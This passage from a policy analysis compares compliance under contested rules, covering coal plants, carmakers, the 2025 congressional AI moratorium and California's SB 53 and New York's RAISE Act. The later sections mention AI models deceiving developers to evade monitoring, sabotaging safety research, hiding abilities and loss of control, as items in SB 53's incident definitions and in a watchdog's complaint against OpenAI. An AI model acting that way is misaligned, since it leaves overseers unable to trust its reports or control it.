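Only 4 of the 30 installations under the settled rules came in the final year, compared with 9 of the 14 under the contested rule. The legal dispute may not explain the whole difference, because natural gas was much cheaper by the time of the federal rule, which made coal plants less worth saving, and the federal rule was stricter than some of the state ones. Gowrisankaran and colleagues therefore built a model of the industry that accounts for both factors. They estimate that companies put the chance of enforcement at 100% in 2012, 43% in 2014 and almost 100% in 2015.

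The 43% may be too low. In the model, companies expect their view of the odds to stay the same until the deadline, so they have no reason to wait for news. If real companies did wait, the 43% partly reflects that waiting and not just doubt about the rule. The recovery in 2015 is easier to accept, since the Court had left the rule standing and the deadline was close.

Uncertainty about the rule also caused some coal plants to close. Suppose a plant expects $50 million in future profit and faces a 50% chance of a $200 million bill for equipment. If it must decide whether to stay open before the court rules, it closes, because staying open would lose $50 million on average. If the court rules first, the plant survives half the time. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that resolving the uncertainty in 2012 instead of 2016 would have raised profits by $1.39 billion but also increased pollution,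 partly because fewer coal plants would have closed.

Several companies said the ruling made little difference to them. Legal Planet's *MATS Rules Declared Invalid in Michigan v. EPA, 5-4* (2015) reports that American Electric Power, Southern Company and FirstEnergy had announced beforehand that losing the rule would not affect their decisions. Two Michigan utilities told Michigan Public (2015) much the same, though the ruling might alter their timing. These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because cheap gas and other pollution rules were already closing coal plants, and because the Court never suspended the mercury rule, so nobody learned what the companies would have done without it.

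In 2018, when the EPA was reconsidering the legal basis for the rule, the Clean Energy Group (2018), a coalition of power companies, joined the main utility associations and two unions in asking the agency to keep the rule. The industry had originally resisted it, but by then had spent an estimated $18 billion on compliance. This change of position fits the idea that firms lose interest in removing a duty once they have paid to comply with it.

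Utilities also had reason to defend the rule because state regulators were still deciding whether to let them charge customers for the equipment, and the charge would be harder to justify without the rule. Bloomberg Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018) reported that American Electric Power, Duke Energy and others wanted the rule kept because they could not recoup the money. A lab that has paid for an audit has no regulator to persuade, so it would have less reason to defend the audit law, unless the law also burdened its rivals.

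### The Clean Power Plan

Opponents of federal environmental rules had won the mercury case only after the industry had spent the money to comply, so they concluded that next time they needed a court to suspend the rule at the start. One opponent told Lederman in 2015 that the Supreme Court might now be more willing to suspend the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Meanwhile, Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell was telling governors that they would face no consequences if they waited to see whether the plan survived.

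The Court suspended the plan in February 2016, six years before its first emission limits were due to apply. McConnell's advice turned out to be right, because the plan never took effect. But Dorsey quotes a group of power producers who opposed the suspension and complained that it was holding up major investments.

The Clean Power Plan aimed to bring the power sector's carbon emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. Emissions were 28% below that level in 2018 and passed the target the following year. Companies had switched from coal to natural gas because gas was cheap, and wind and solar power had become much less expensive. A few companies may have kept building with the plan in mind, in case a later government revived it, but we can't distinguish them in the national total from companies that were just following fuel prices.

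An observer looking only at emissions would conclude that the industry had prepared thoroughly for a rule it was free to ignore. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI labs. A lab that invites outside testers may be preparing for a state law, but it may also want to reassure customers or find faults before release. The timing of the decision and whether the arrangement fits the details of a particular statute are better evidence of the law's influence than the testing itself.

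### Carmakers and California's waiver

The Clean Air Act lets California set its own vehicle emission standards if the EPA grants a waiver, and other states may then adopt them. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed to freeze federal standards at their 2020 level and withdraw California's authority to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. Carmakers plan models years ahead, so they had to choose engines and batteries before they knew whose rules would apply.

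Carmakers split over California's vehicle emissions rules. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new vehicles nationwide by about 3.7% a year through the 2026 model year. This was less strict than the standards then in place but much stricter than the freeze the federal government had proposed. In September the EPA withdrew the waiver that let California set its own standards. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler then joined the court case on the federal government's side.

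The four automakers that signed knew what standard they would have to meet whichever side won, and each could plan on three large competitors meeting the same one. The others kept the chance of a looser rule. All of them faced the same legal odds, so legal uncertainty can't explain the split by itself. Differences in product plans probably mattered more. Volkswagen, for example, had committed itself heavily to electric cars after its diesel scandal and had less to fear from California's rules.

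A company's side in court was also a poor guide to what it was building. General Motors dropped its support for Washington soon after the 2020 presidential election, and two months later announced that it aimed to sell only zero-emission cars by 2035. Toyota and Fiat Chrysler's successor, Stellantis, left the case in early 2021, and the EPA restored the waiver in 2022. A carmaker that had relied on the 2019 withdrawal would have had less than three years of relief, shorter than the time it takes to develop many new models.

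Congress made the next attempt in May 2025, when it passed resolutions to cancel three California waivers, including the one behind the state's plan to phase out sales of new petrol cars by 2035. President Trump signed them in June. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel agency rules by simple majority. The Act also stops an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form, so a later administration could not restore the waivers as easily as the EPA had reversed the 2019 decision. California and other states sued, arguing that a waiver isn't a rule the Act covers.

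Voluntary agreements also proved fragile. In 2023 the main truck makers promised California that they would meet its standards even if the state lost its authority to enforce them. In August 2025 four of them sued to get out of the deal. California expected them to keep it, while the federal government had told them not to. A lab that signs a safety agreement with a state to avoid legal uncertainty could face the same conflict.

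### How AI labs differ

Gowrisankaran and colleagues could compare hundreds of generators, some under settled rules and some under a contested one. Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, and a federal statute would free all of them from the same state duties at the same time, so there is no group of labs without this uncertainty to compare them with. The main evidence is therefore when each lab prepared, and with so few companies, one chief executive's opinions could explain much of the pattern.

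Compliance is also cheap for a lab. The EIA put the cost of a scrubber for a 500-megawatt plant at about $114 million. If a lab's compliance programme cost $10 million, the figure assumed in the two-period model above, that would be 2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the biggest labs. But the stronger reason to prepare early is that a big lab could lose far more than the programme's cost if a late audit held up a major model.

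A lab is also unlikely to leave the market over an audit, whereas dozens of coal plants did so over the mercury rule. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that if plants had been unlikely to close, settling the rule's fate early would have reduced pollution. The result that applies to labs is therefore that doubt about a rule reduces compliance when an industry is going to stay in business anyway.

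A scrubber only cleans exhaust gas at one plant, but much of a lab's compliance capacity has other uses. Doubt about whether the rules will survive will therefore probably delay records and incident procedures less than it delayed scrubbers in Florida and Texas, though it could delay auditor contracts just as much.

Technological change gives labs more reason to delay than it gave power companies. A scrubber ordered in 2005 would still work in 2015, so a power company that put off buying one was probably thinking about the law or the price of fuel. A lab may put off designing an audit because tests written for today's models may not suit the ones it will be selling in 2028. It may also expect AI tools to make the checking cheaper. Both are good reasons to wait even if the law is certain to survive, and an outsider can't tell them apart from waiting for Congress.

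## The 2025 moratorium attempt and the 99 to 1 Senate vote

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill that could pass the Senate without any Democratic votes. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still pending, so Congress was considering blocking state duties before any frontier lab had to prepare for them.

### What the House passed

The moratorium first appeared in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), dated 11 May, in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years after the bill became law. The last term was broad enough to cover a statistical formula for scoring loan applicants. The House passed the whole budget bill on 22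 May by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Axios (2025) described the House version as a moratorium on states passing AI legislation, but the text barred only enforcement. Legislatures could have kept passing AI laws, and states could have enforced them once the ten-year moratorium ended in 2035. Few labs would have spent money in 2025 to prepare for enforcement a decade away.

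AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an archive copy of the House text, lists three conditions for a law to escape the moratorium. Its main purpose had to be to make AI easier to deploy. It could place no substantive requirement on AI unless federal law did so, or unless a general law treated comparable technology in the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all three, which made the exceptions narrower than they looked. An ordinary privacy statute, for example, would meet the second condition because it treats AI like other software, but it would fail the first because its main purpose is not to make AI easier to deploy.

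*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported the moratorium, suggested that courts might read ambiguous wording in the states' favour and apply the moratorium only to laws aimed directly at AI. That reading might have protected the privacy statute, but not a frontier safety law.

The House text would almost certainly have made all three kinds of state duty unenforceable. Its ban on "documentation" requirements covered duties to publish a safety framework or a transparency report, and its ban on "performance" requirements covered tests that a model must pass before release. The catch-all "other requirement" would have covered audits and duties to run tests and report the results, with no pass mark. A state would have had only a weak argument that an audit regulates a company and not its models, because the auditor would be checking how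 the company manages its models' risks. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, included transparency and accountability duties for developers among the five areas of state law it examined for risk.

Shortly before the House vote, the bill's managers exempted from the moratorium any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. A state that wanted to keep a publication duty could therefore have tried making violations a crime, and a lab's executives would then have faced prosecution where they might otherwise have faced a fine.

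The bill contained no federal safety duty to replace the state ones, so a lab could not have justified hiring an auditor early on the grounds that a federal audit rule would follow.

### The Senate rewrite

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. The Senate's Byrd rule limits reconciliation bills to provisions that bear directly on the budget, and a plain ban on state regulation had little to do with federal spending. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted federal control of AI policy, told reporters he was unsure the ban could survive Senate procedure, according to Fortune (2025).

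Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tried to solve this by linking the ban to money. On 5 June his committee released a version tied to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that pays states to extend high-speed internet. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared it on 22 June and then reopened her review. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported her second ruling on 27 June, which allowed the provision to stay if its conditions applied only to $500 million of new funding and not to existing broadband money.

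The drafts differed on whether the moratorium would have voided state laws or only cost states money, so the label "broadband condition" does not show which would have happened. In the 5 June version, one clause withheld broadband funds from states that broke the moratorium. A separate clause imposed the moratorium itself. It barred every "eligible entity", which included every state, from enforcing AI laws, and it did not mention funding. The Center for American Progress, in *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State*, concluded that a state could not escape the ban by refusing the money. The think tank opposed the moratorium, but the wording supports its reading.

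Cruz's committee rewrote the text on 25 June and called the ban a "temporary pause". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* said the pause would bind a state "if - and only if" it chose to take part of the new $500 million. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she warned that the Commerce Department could withdraw a state's existing grant and attach the AI condition when it paid the money out again. Her example was Utah, which had $317 million at stake and had already passed laws requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI.

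Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for LawAI, found that a state that took any of the new federal broadband money and later broke the pause on AI regulation, even by accident, could lose its whole broadband grant. A state that took none was much safer, though they thought it might still have to accept the pause as a condition if the Commerce Department withdrew its grant for another reason, such as poor performance.

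The pause would have put grants at risk for a state that accepted the money. Bullock and Arnold thought that companies could probably also enforce it themselves, because Congress had used similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act and courts had allowed airlines to sue under it. A lab could have asked a federal judge to stop the state from enforcing its law, or raised the pause as a defence if the state sued. A second commentary, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), argued that this right to sue broke the Byrd rule, since a lawsuit by an outside company is not a term of a federal grant. The parliamentarian apparently never ruled on the point.

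| Version | Length | States bound | Effect on a duty to publish, test or audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, 11 May | 10 years | All | Unenforceable |
| House-passed, 22 May | 10 years | All | Unenforceable unless breach was a crime |
| Senate, 5 June | 10 years | All, on the plain wording | Unenforceable |
| Senate, 25 June | 10 years | Those taking new money | Unenforceable in those states only |
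| Blackburn–Cruz, 29 June | 5 years | Those taking new money | Unenforceable in those states only |

The later Senate versions would therefore have done much less to block future state duties on labs than the headlines suggested. The bill set aside $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating bulk contracts, and an equal split of the rest among the 50 states would have given each about $9.5 million. A state that badly wanted to regulate frontier labs would probably have turned the money down. Cruz had rewritten the ban to satisfy the budget rules, and this made it easiest to refuse for the states whose laws most worried the industry.

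### The five-year compromise and the vote

Cruz still lacked votes in his own party. The Texas Tribune (2025) listed Republican senators Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson, Rand Paul and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee among his fiercest opponents. According to Axios (2025), some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws, and others worried about the broadband grants.

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. It cut the pause to five years and listed kinds of general law that states could keep enforcing, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness. Those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), also replaced the "and" in the House exceptions, so a general law no longer needed promoting AI as its main purpose to qualify. It dropped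 the House's exception for criminal penalties.

The burden test might have defeated the purpose of the deal. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, published that evening, thought the amendment would probably fail to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* saw the list as only clarifying which laws were already exempt. Neither reading would have helped a frontier safety law, because such a law is not a general law.

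Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday. In a statement to the trade publication MeriTalk, she said the provision could let large technology companies continue exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". That night Cruz told the Senate that the deal would have passed easily and that President Trump had liked it, then withdrew the amendment. Since many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, he suggested using a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's motion to strike the whole section. A voice vote leaves no record of how each senator voted.

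Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. The motion passed by 99 to 1, with Cruz in favour and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Because Cruz had withdrawn the compromise, the senators struck out the ten-year version and its $500 million. The Congressional Record dates the vote 30 June, the day the session began, but the Senate voted at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), a legislative tracking record, also gives 1 July. The budget bill became law on 4 July with no limit on state AI regulation.

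### The case for a pause and the case against

Supporters worried most about a patchwork of state rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the US Chamber of Commerce argued that conflicting laws would hurt small businesses most, and a startup association called the cost of compliance a complete barrier to entry. This is a reasonable objection to laws that cover a wide range of companies, such as every company that uses AI to screen job applicants. It is a weak objection to the frontier safety laws that states later passed, which mainly bind the largest developers and closely resemble one another. In June 2025, though, nobody could be sure that the states would pass such similar laws.

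Moreno argued that because AI does not stop at state borders, Congress should use its constitutional power over interstate commerce. Congress could have used that power to write a national AI law, but the moratorium would have used it to stop states from regulating AI while leaving national rules for later. Null, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told StateScoop that a good federal standard might have justified preempting some state laws, but that removing them on the promise of future action was "completely unreasonable".

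Supporters replied that a pause would give Congress time to write better rules. Will Rinehart of AEI called it a pragmatic way to put good regulation ahead of fast regulation. Blackburn told the Senate that its record gave no reason to expect better rules, since it had failed to pass bills on online privacy and AI imitations of performers while the states had acted. Her argument is stronger, at least for a ten-year pause with no deadline for Congress. Companies already free from state rules would have had little reason to press for federal ones.

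Cruz's committee also warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China if states over-regulated. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that backed the pause, said in the same collection that the country was winning the race, although states had already passed many AI laws. Neither statement helps much in judging the frontier laws, because no state had yet enforced one. A duty to publish a safety framework seems unlikely to make a large lab lose its lead, but a duty to hold back a model until outsiders had tested it might slow the lab down.

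The moratorium met broad opposition in the states. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) describes a protest letter from 260 Republican state lawmakers, 259 Democrats and one independent. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's office counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Cruz answered that the later Senate version was voluntary, which was largely true, and that no single state should set the rules for the whole country. The second point is harder to dismiss for frontier models, since a lab is unlikely to build separate versions for California and Texas.

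Child safety probably influenced more votes than frontier safety did. Cruz's side argued that general laws on child abuse material and online safety would remain in force. That would have protected a law against abusive images regardless of how they were made, but it was unclear whether a law written specifically for AI chatbots would survive. Blackburn and the governors were defending laws of this kind, and they might not have fought as hard for a duty to audit labs.

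### What the labs said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the idea with Cruz at a Senate hearing in May, before the House committee released its text. According to PBS, he said it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules. That concern supports having one federal rule as much as having none, and it was not an endorsement of the bill that followed. Google's request for federal preemption, described above, was more direct.

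Anthropic opposed the moratorium but was open to federal preemption. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times on 5 June that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so quickly. He proposed a federal standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks, and he accepted that it could then supersede state laws. Such a standard would have required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing, so most of its existing preparation would have remained useful.

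Meta and Microsoft were less visible. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year bar. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, publicly asked senators to keep the provision. Members may disagree with a trade group's letter, and press accounts of private lobbying are weaker evidence than a signed statement. Still, the reports are consistent with the prediction that companies will share the cost of lobbying against a duty through an association.

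These positions don't show how much any lab was spending on compliance. Anthropic might have opposed the moratorium because it had already prepared, because it wanted its rivals to bear the same duties, or because Amodei thought the risks were serious. He would have written much the same article in each case.

### What a lab could learn from the vote

The 99 to 1 vote was a poor guide for labs trying to gauge support for state AI laws. Cruz had promoted the moratorium for two months, yet he voted to strike it. The provision had already lost before the roll call, and senators gained nothing by defending it. The Senate recorded a tally only because Blackburn did not accept a voice vote. The House's 215 to 214 vote is no better a guide, because members were voting on a huge tax and spending bill in which AI was a minor item.

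The position a day earlier is more informative than the final vote. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to strike the section, four Republican defections would be enough to remove it. The Texas Tribune named four opponents, and Inside Privacy reports that Susan Collins of Maine also joined the effort to strike. Even with Blackburn on his side, Cruz would have had to win over at least one of the others. His claim that the compromise would have passed easily is doubtful, as is the idea that it never had a chance, because the real margin was probably a few votes.

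Blackburn's reasons also left room for preemption. She said Congress could not block the states *until* it passed federal legislation that would preempt them, such as a children's online safety bill and a privacy framework. A senator with that view might support a federal AI law that overrode state audits, provided it protected children. Support for preemption outlasted the vote. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would stop states from requiring tests before a model's release.

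The episode should still have made a lab more confident that state duties would survive for the next year or two. Reconciliation was the easiest route for a bill with little Democratic support, and it had failed. Most other bills would need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven Democrats, who would probably demand federal safety rules in return. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed to digital privacy as the nearest precedent. States had passed their own privacy laws while disagreement over preemption repeatedly blocked federal ones. If AI followed the same course, labs would face state duties for a long time.

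Labs had less reason to be confident that a duty several years away would survive, because Congress could keep trying to preempt it. State lawmakers told reporters that they expected further attempts, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), published the day after the vote. Suppose a lab expected four attempts before an audit duty began and gave each a 15% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the duty would have a 52% chance of surviving them all, slightly below the 56% threshold for an investment with no other use. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the duty would have a 66% chance of surviving, and the lab should invest. A lab could not determine from a single defeat whether 10% or 15% was closer to the true chance.

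The vote mattered less for incident reporting and other work that keeps most of its value even without a legal duty, because few observers could have put the odds of a duty taking effect below the 11% threshold even while the moratorium was pending. After 1 July, the main reason to delay hiring an auditor was that no state had yet passed an audit law.

### The defence bill

The next attempt came within five months. According to the Center for American Progress's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws*, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering on 17 November 2025 putting preemption in the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, so members often try to attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own. The Byrd rule does not apply to it, so drafters could have preempted state laws directly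 without tying the ban to a grant.

President Trump publicly backed a single federal standard the next day and suggested the defence bill as one way to pass it. But leaders of both parties negotiate the bill, and it needs Democratic votes in the Senate. Members of both parties objected, and in early December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans would look for another way to pass preemption. The final defence bill did not include preemption.

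This failure produced no roll call, but it was arguably better evidence for a lab than the 99 to 1 vote, because the backers of preemption had the president's support and a bill that Congress was almost certain to pass, and they still could not get preemption into the text. By then California had enacted SB 53, and a lab that had waited for Congress to remove its duties had less than a month left to prepare.

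## The California and New York laws of 2025

When Congress dropped preemption from the defence bill in December 2025, California's SB 53 was weeks from taking effect and New York's RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Hochul's signature. She signed it on 19 December, eight days after Executive Order 14365. Governor Gavin Newsom had already presented SB 53 as a substitute for missing federal rules. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he argued in his signing statement that the state should shape AI policy outside California, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

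### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places some duties on smaller companies as well as on large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers need a framework, and the penalty clause mentions only them, so a smaller developer that ignored its reporting duties would apparently face no fine under the Act.

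Because coverage depends on computing power, the law would not apply to a company that trained an equally dangerous model with less of it. The Act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

A framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the company's response to incidents. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. It must review the framework at least once a year.

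The basic transparency report contains product information, including a release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large developer adds its risk summaries and the statement about outside evaluators. The Act doesn't require the developer to name the evaluators, describe the access they had or publish their findings separately. One or two accurate sentences about the evaluators would probably satisfy the Act's wording.

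A lab must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to outsiders, so it can use the model internally for months before reporting publicly. A large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments for internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The Act exempts these summaries from public records requests.

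California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

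Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement or breaking its own framework. The Act excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but contains no such excuse for breaking the framework.

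The drafters also planned for the possibility that only part of the Act would survive. The Act ceases to apply only "to the extent" that federal law preempts it, and if a court strikes down one provision, the rest remain in force. A lab should therefore estimate separately how likely each duty is to survive. For example, a federal rule on incident reports might displace California's reporting deadlines without affecting the framework duty.

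### New York's two texts

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it, and Hochul did so with the RAISE Act. The original bill defined covered companies by how much they had spent on computing. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) says the agreed changes replace that test with the $500 million revenue threshold, lower the penalties and create an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Until Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, the enacted text contained duties that almost nobody expected to take effect. A lab that planned around the agreed version took little risk, because Hochul and the legislature's leaders had both committed to it.

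The bargaining was tougher than the joint announcement implied. MultiState says Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, accepted much of the California wording but kept several New York provisions, including faster incident reporting.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
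| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | No | No |

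The New York penalties in the table come from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Another firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, gives a flat cap of $1 million per violation. The difference matters little to a company with billions in revenue, which would probably worry more about a public finding that it had broken its safety promises.

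New York's RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. That excludes almost no models from a lab that sells nationwide. A lab that complied with California's law in January 2026 had already done most of the work for New York. It still had to report incidents faster and watch for new rules from New York's financial regulator, but both take so little effort that even serious doubt about the act would hardly justify waiting.

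### How the audits dropped out

California's SB 53 followed SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 recommended an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify". In July, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he would turn SB 53 into a transparency law based on the group's recommendations.

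An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, which suggests that legislators doubted whether enough qualified auditors existed. According to the California Legislature, Assembly amendments of 5 September 2025 inserted the present Act into the bill, and the bill no longer contained the audit duty when Newsom signed it on 29 September. The signed law relied more on trust than on verification, because the state could check a company's account of itself only by reading what the company sent, listening to whistleblowers or opening an investigation.

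The public explanations concern the bill as a whole more than the audit clause. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 more favourably, as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers accountable. Both accounts can be true. A sponsor who had already lost one bill to a veto had good reason to drop a duty that would not begin for more than four years.

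New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement too. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, says the bill changed after legislators passed it because industry pressure clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. Hochul objected that the bill lacked specificity, and that objection would apply to an audit duty with no agreed standards. But she was criticising the bill in general, so this is only a possible reason for leaving audits out.

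By late 2025, California and New York, the two states that mattered most, had both considered audit duties and backed away. Illinois legislators passed one in the summer of 2026. A lab could reasonably have concluded in late 2025 that state audit duties were no longer politically viable, but if it had cancelled its audit plans for that reason, it would have misjudged the odds, and Congress would have played no part in the mistake.

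### How a federal standard can satisfy state law

SB 53's federal equivalence clause works in four steps.

1. The Office of Emergency Services identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting critical safety incidents. Its requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to send reports to California.
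2. The Office may then adopt a regulation designating that standard. The Act does not oblige it to.
3. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the Office.
4. From then on, the developer complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates California law.

The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office cancels the designation, which it must do if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions.

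Because guidance documents qualify, a federal agency could supply the standard without a new statute from Congress. California law would then require a developer that opted in to follow guidance that was voluntary at the federal level.

California's equivalence clause covers only incident reporting. A developer can't use it to avoid publishing a framework or a transparency report, however thorough the federal equivalent. New York's law also has an equivalence clause, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

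These clauses preserve more of the value of early preparation because they spare a lab from complying separately with two overlapping regimes. Suppose a lab builds a system for spotting incidents, deciding which ones count and reporting them within 15 days. Congress then sets a 10-day federal deadline as a floor, leaving state law in place. Without the clause, the lab might have to file two reports under two definitions. The clause lets it adapt its existing system to the federal deadline and satisfy both governments with one report. Because any federal standard the state accepts must be substantially equivalent to its own, most of what the lab built for California will be useful under that standard.

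In the two-period model, if this overlap raised a reporting system's residual value from 60% to 90%, the base-case threshold for building early would fall from 0.33 to 0.11. A lab that has already raised p because a federal duty may replace the state one should not also raise the residual value for that reason, since that would count the same benefit twice.

The clause cannot help a lab if Congress preempts the state duty, whether Congress replaces it with an equivalent duty or with nothing. With an equivalent federal duty, the lab would follow federal law, and its reporting system would still be useful. The clause also gives a lab no reason to wait for federal action, because the state deadline applies until the Office has designated a standard and the developer has opted in.

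### SB 53's first year

The first public accusation of a violation came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high" under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

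OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, although the company said it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so he was not neutral, but his argument rests on a public document.

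OpenAI would not be in breach if a court accepted its reading. If the court rejected that reading, the company's sincerity might not help much, because the Act's good-faith exception covers false statements but not failures to follow a framework. A cautious lab would make its promises more precise. The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

The Midas Project's second complaint concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document published in May to meet the new legal requirements. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promised in the framework to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the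 full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its safety work, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. But SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments carried out under a company's frontier AI framework, and the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. The missing tiers don't prove that OpenAI failed to assess that risk, but if it did assess it, it still had to publish a summary. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

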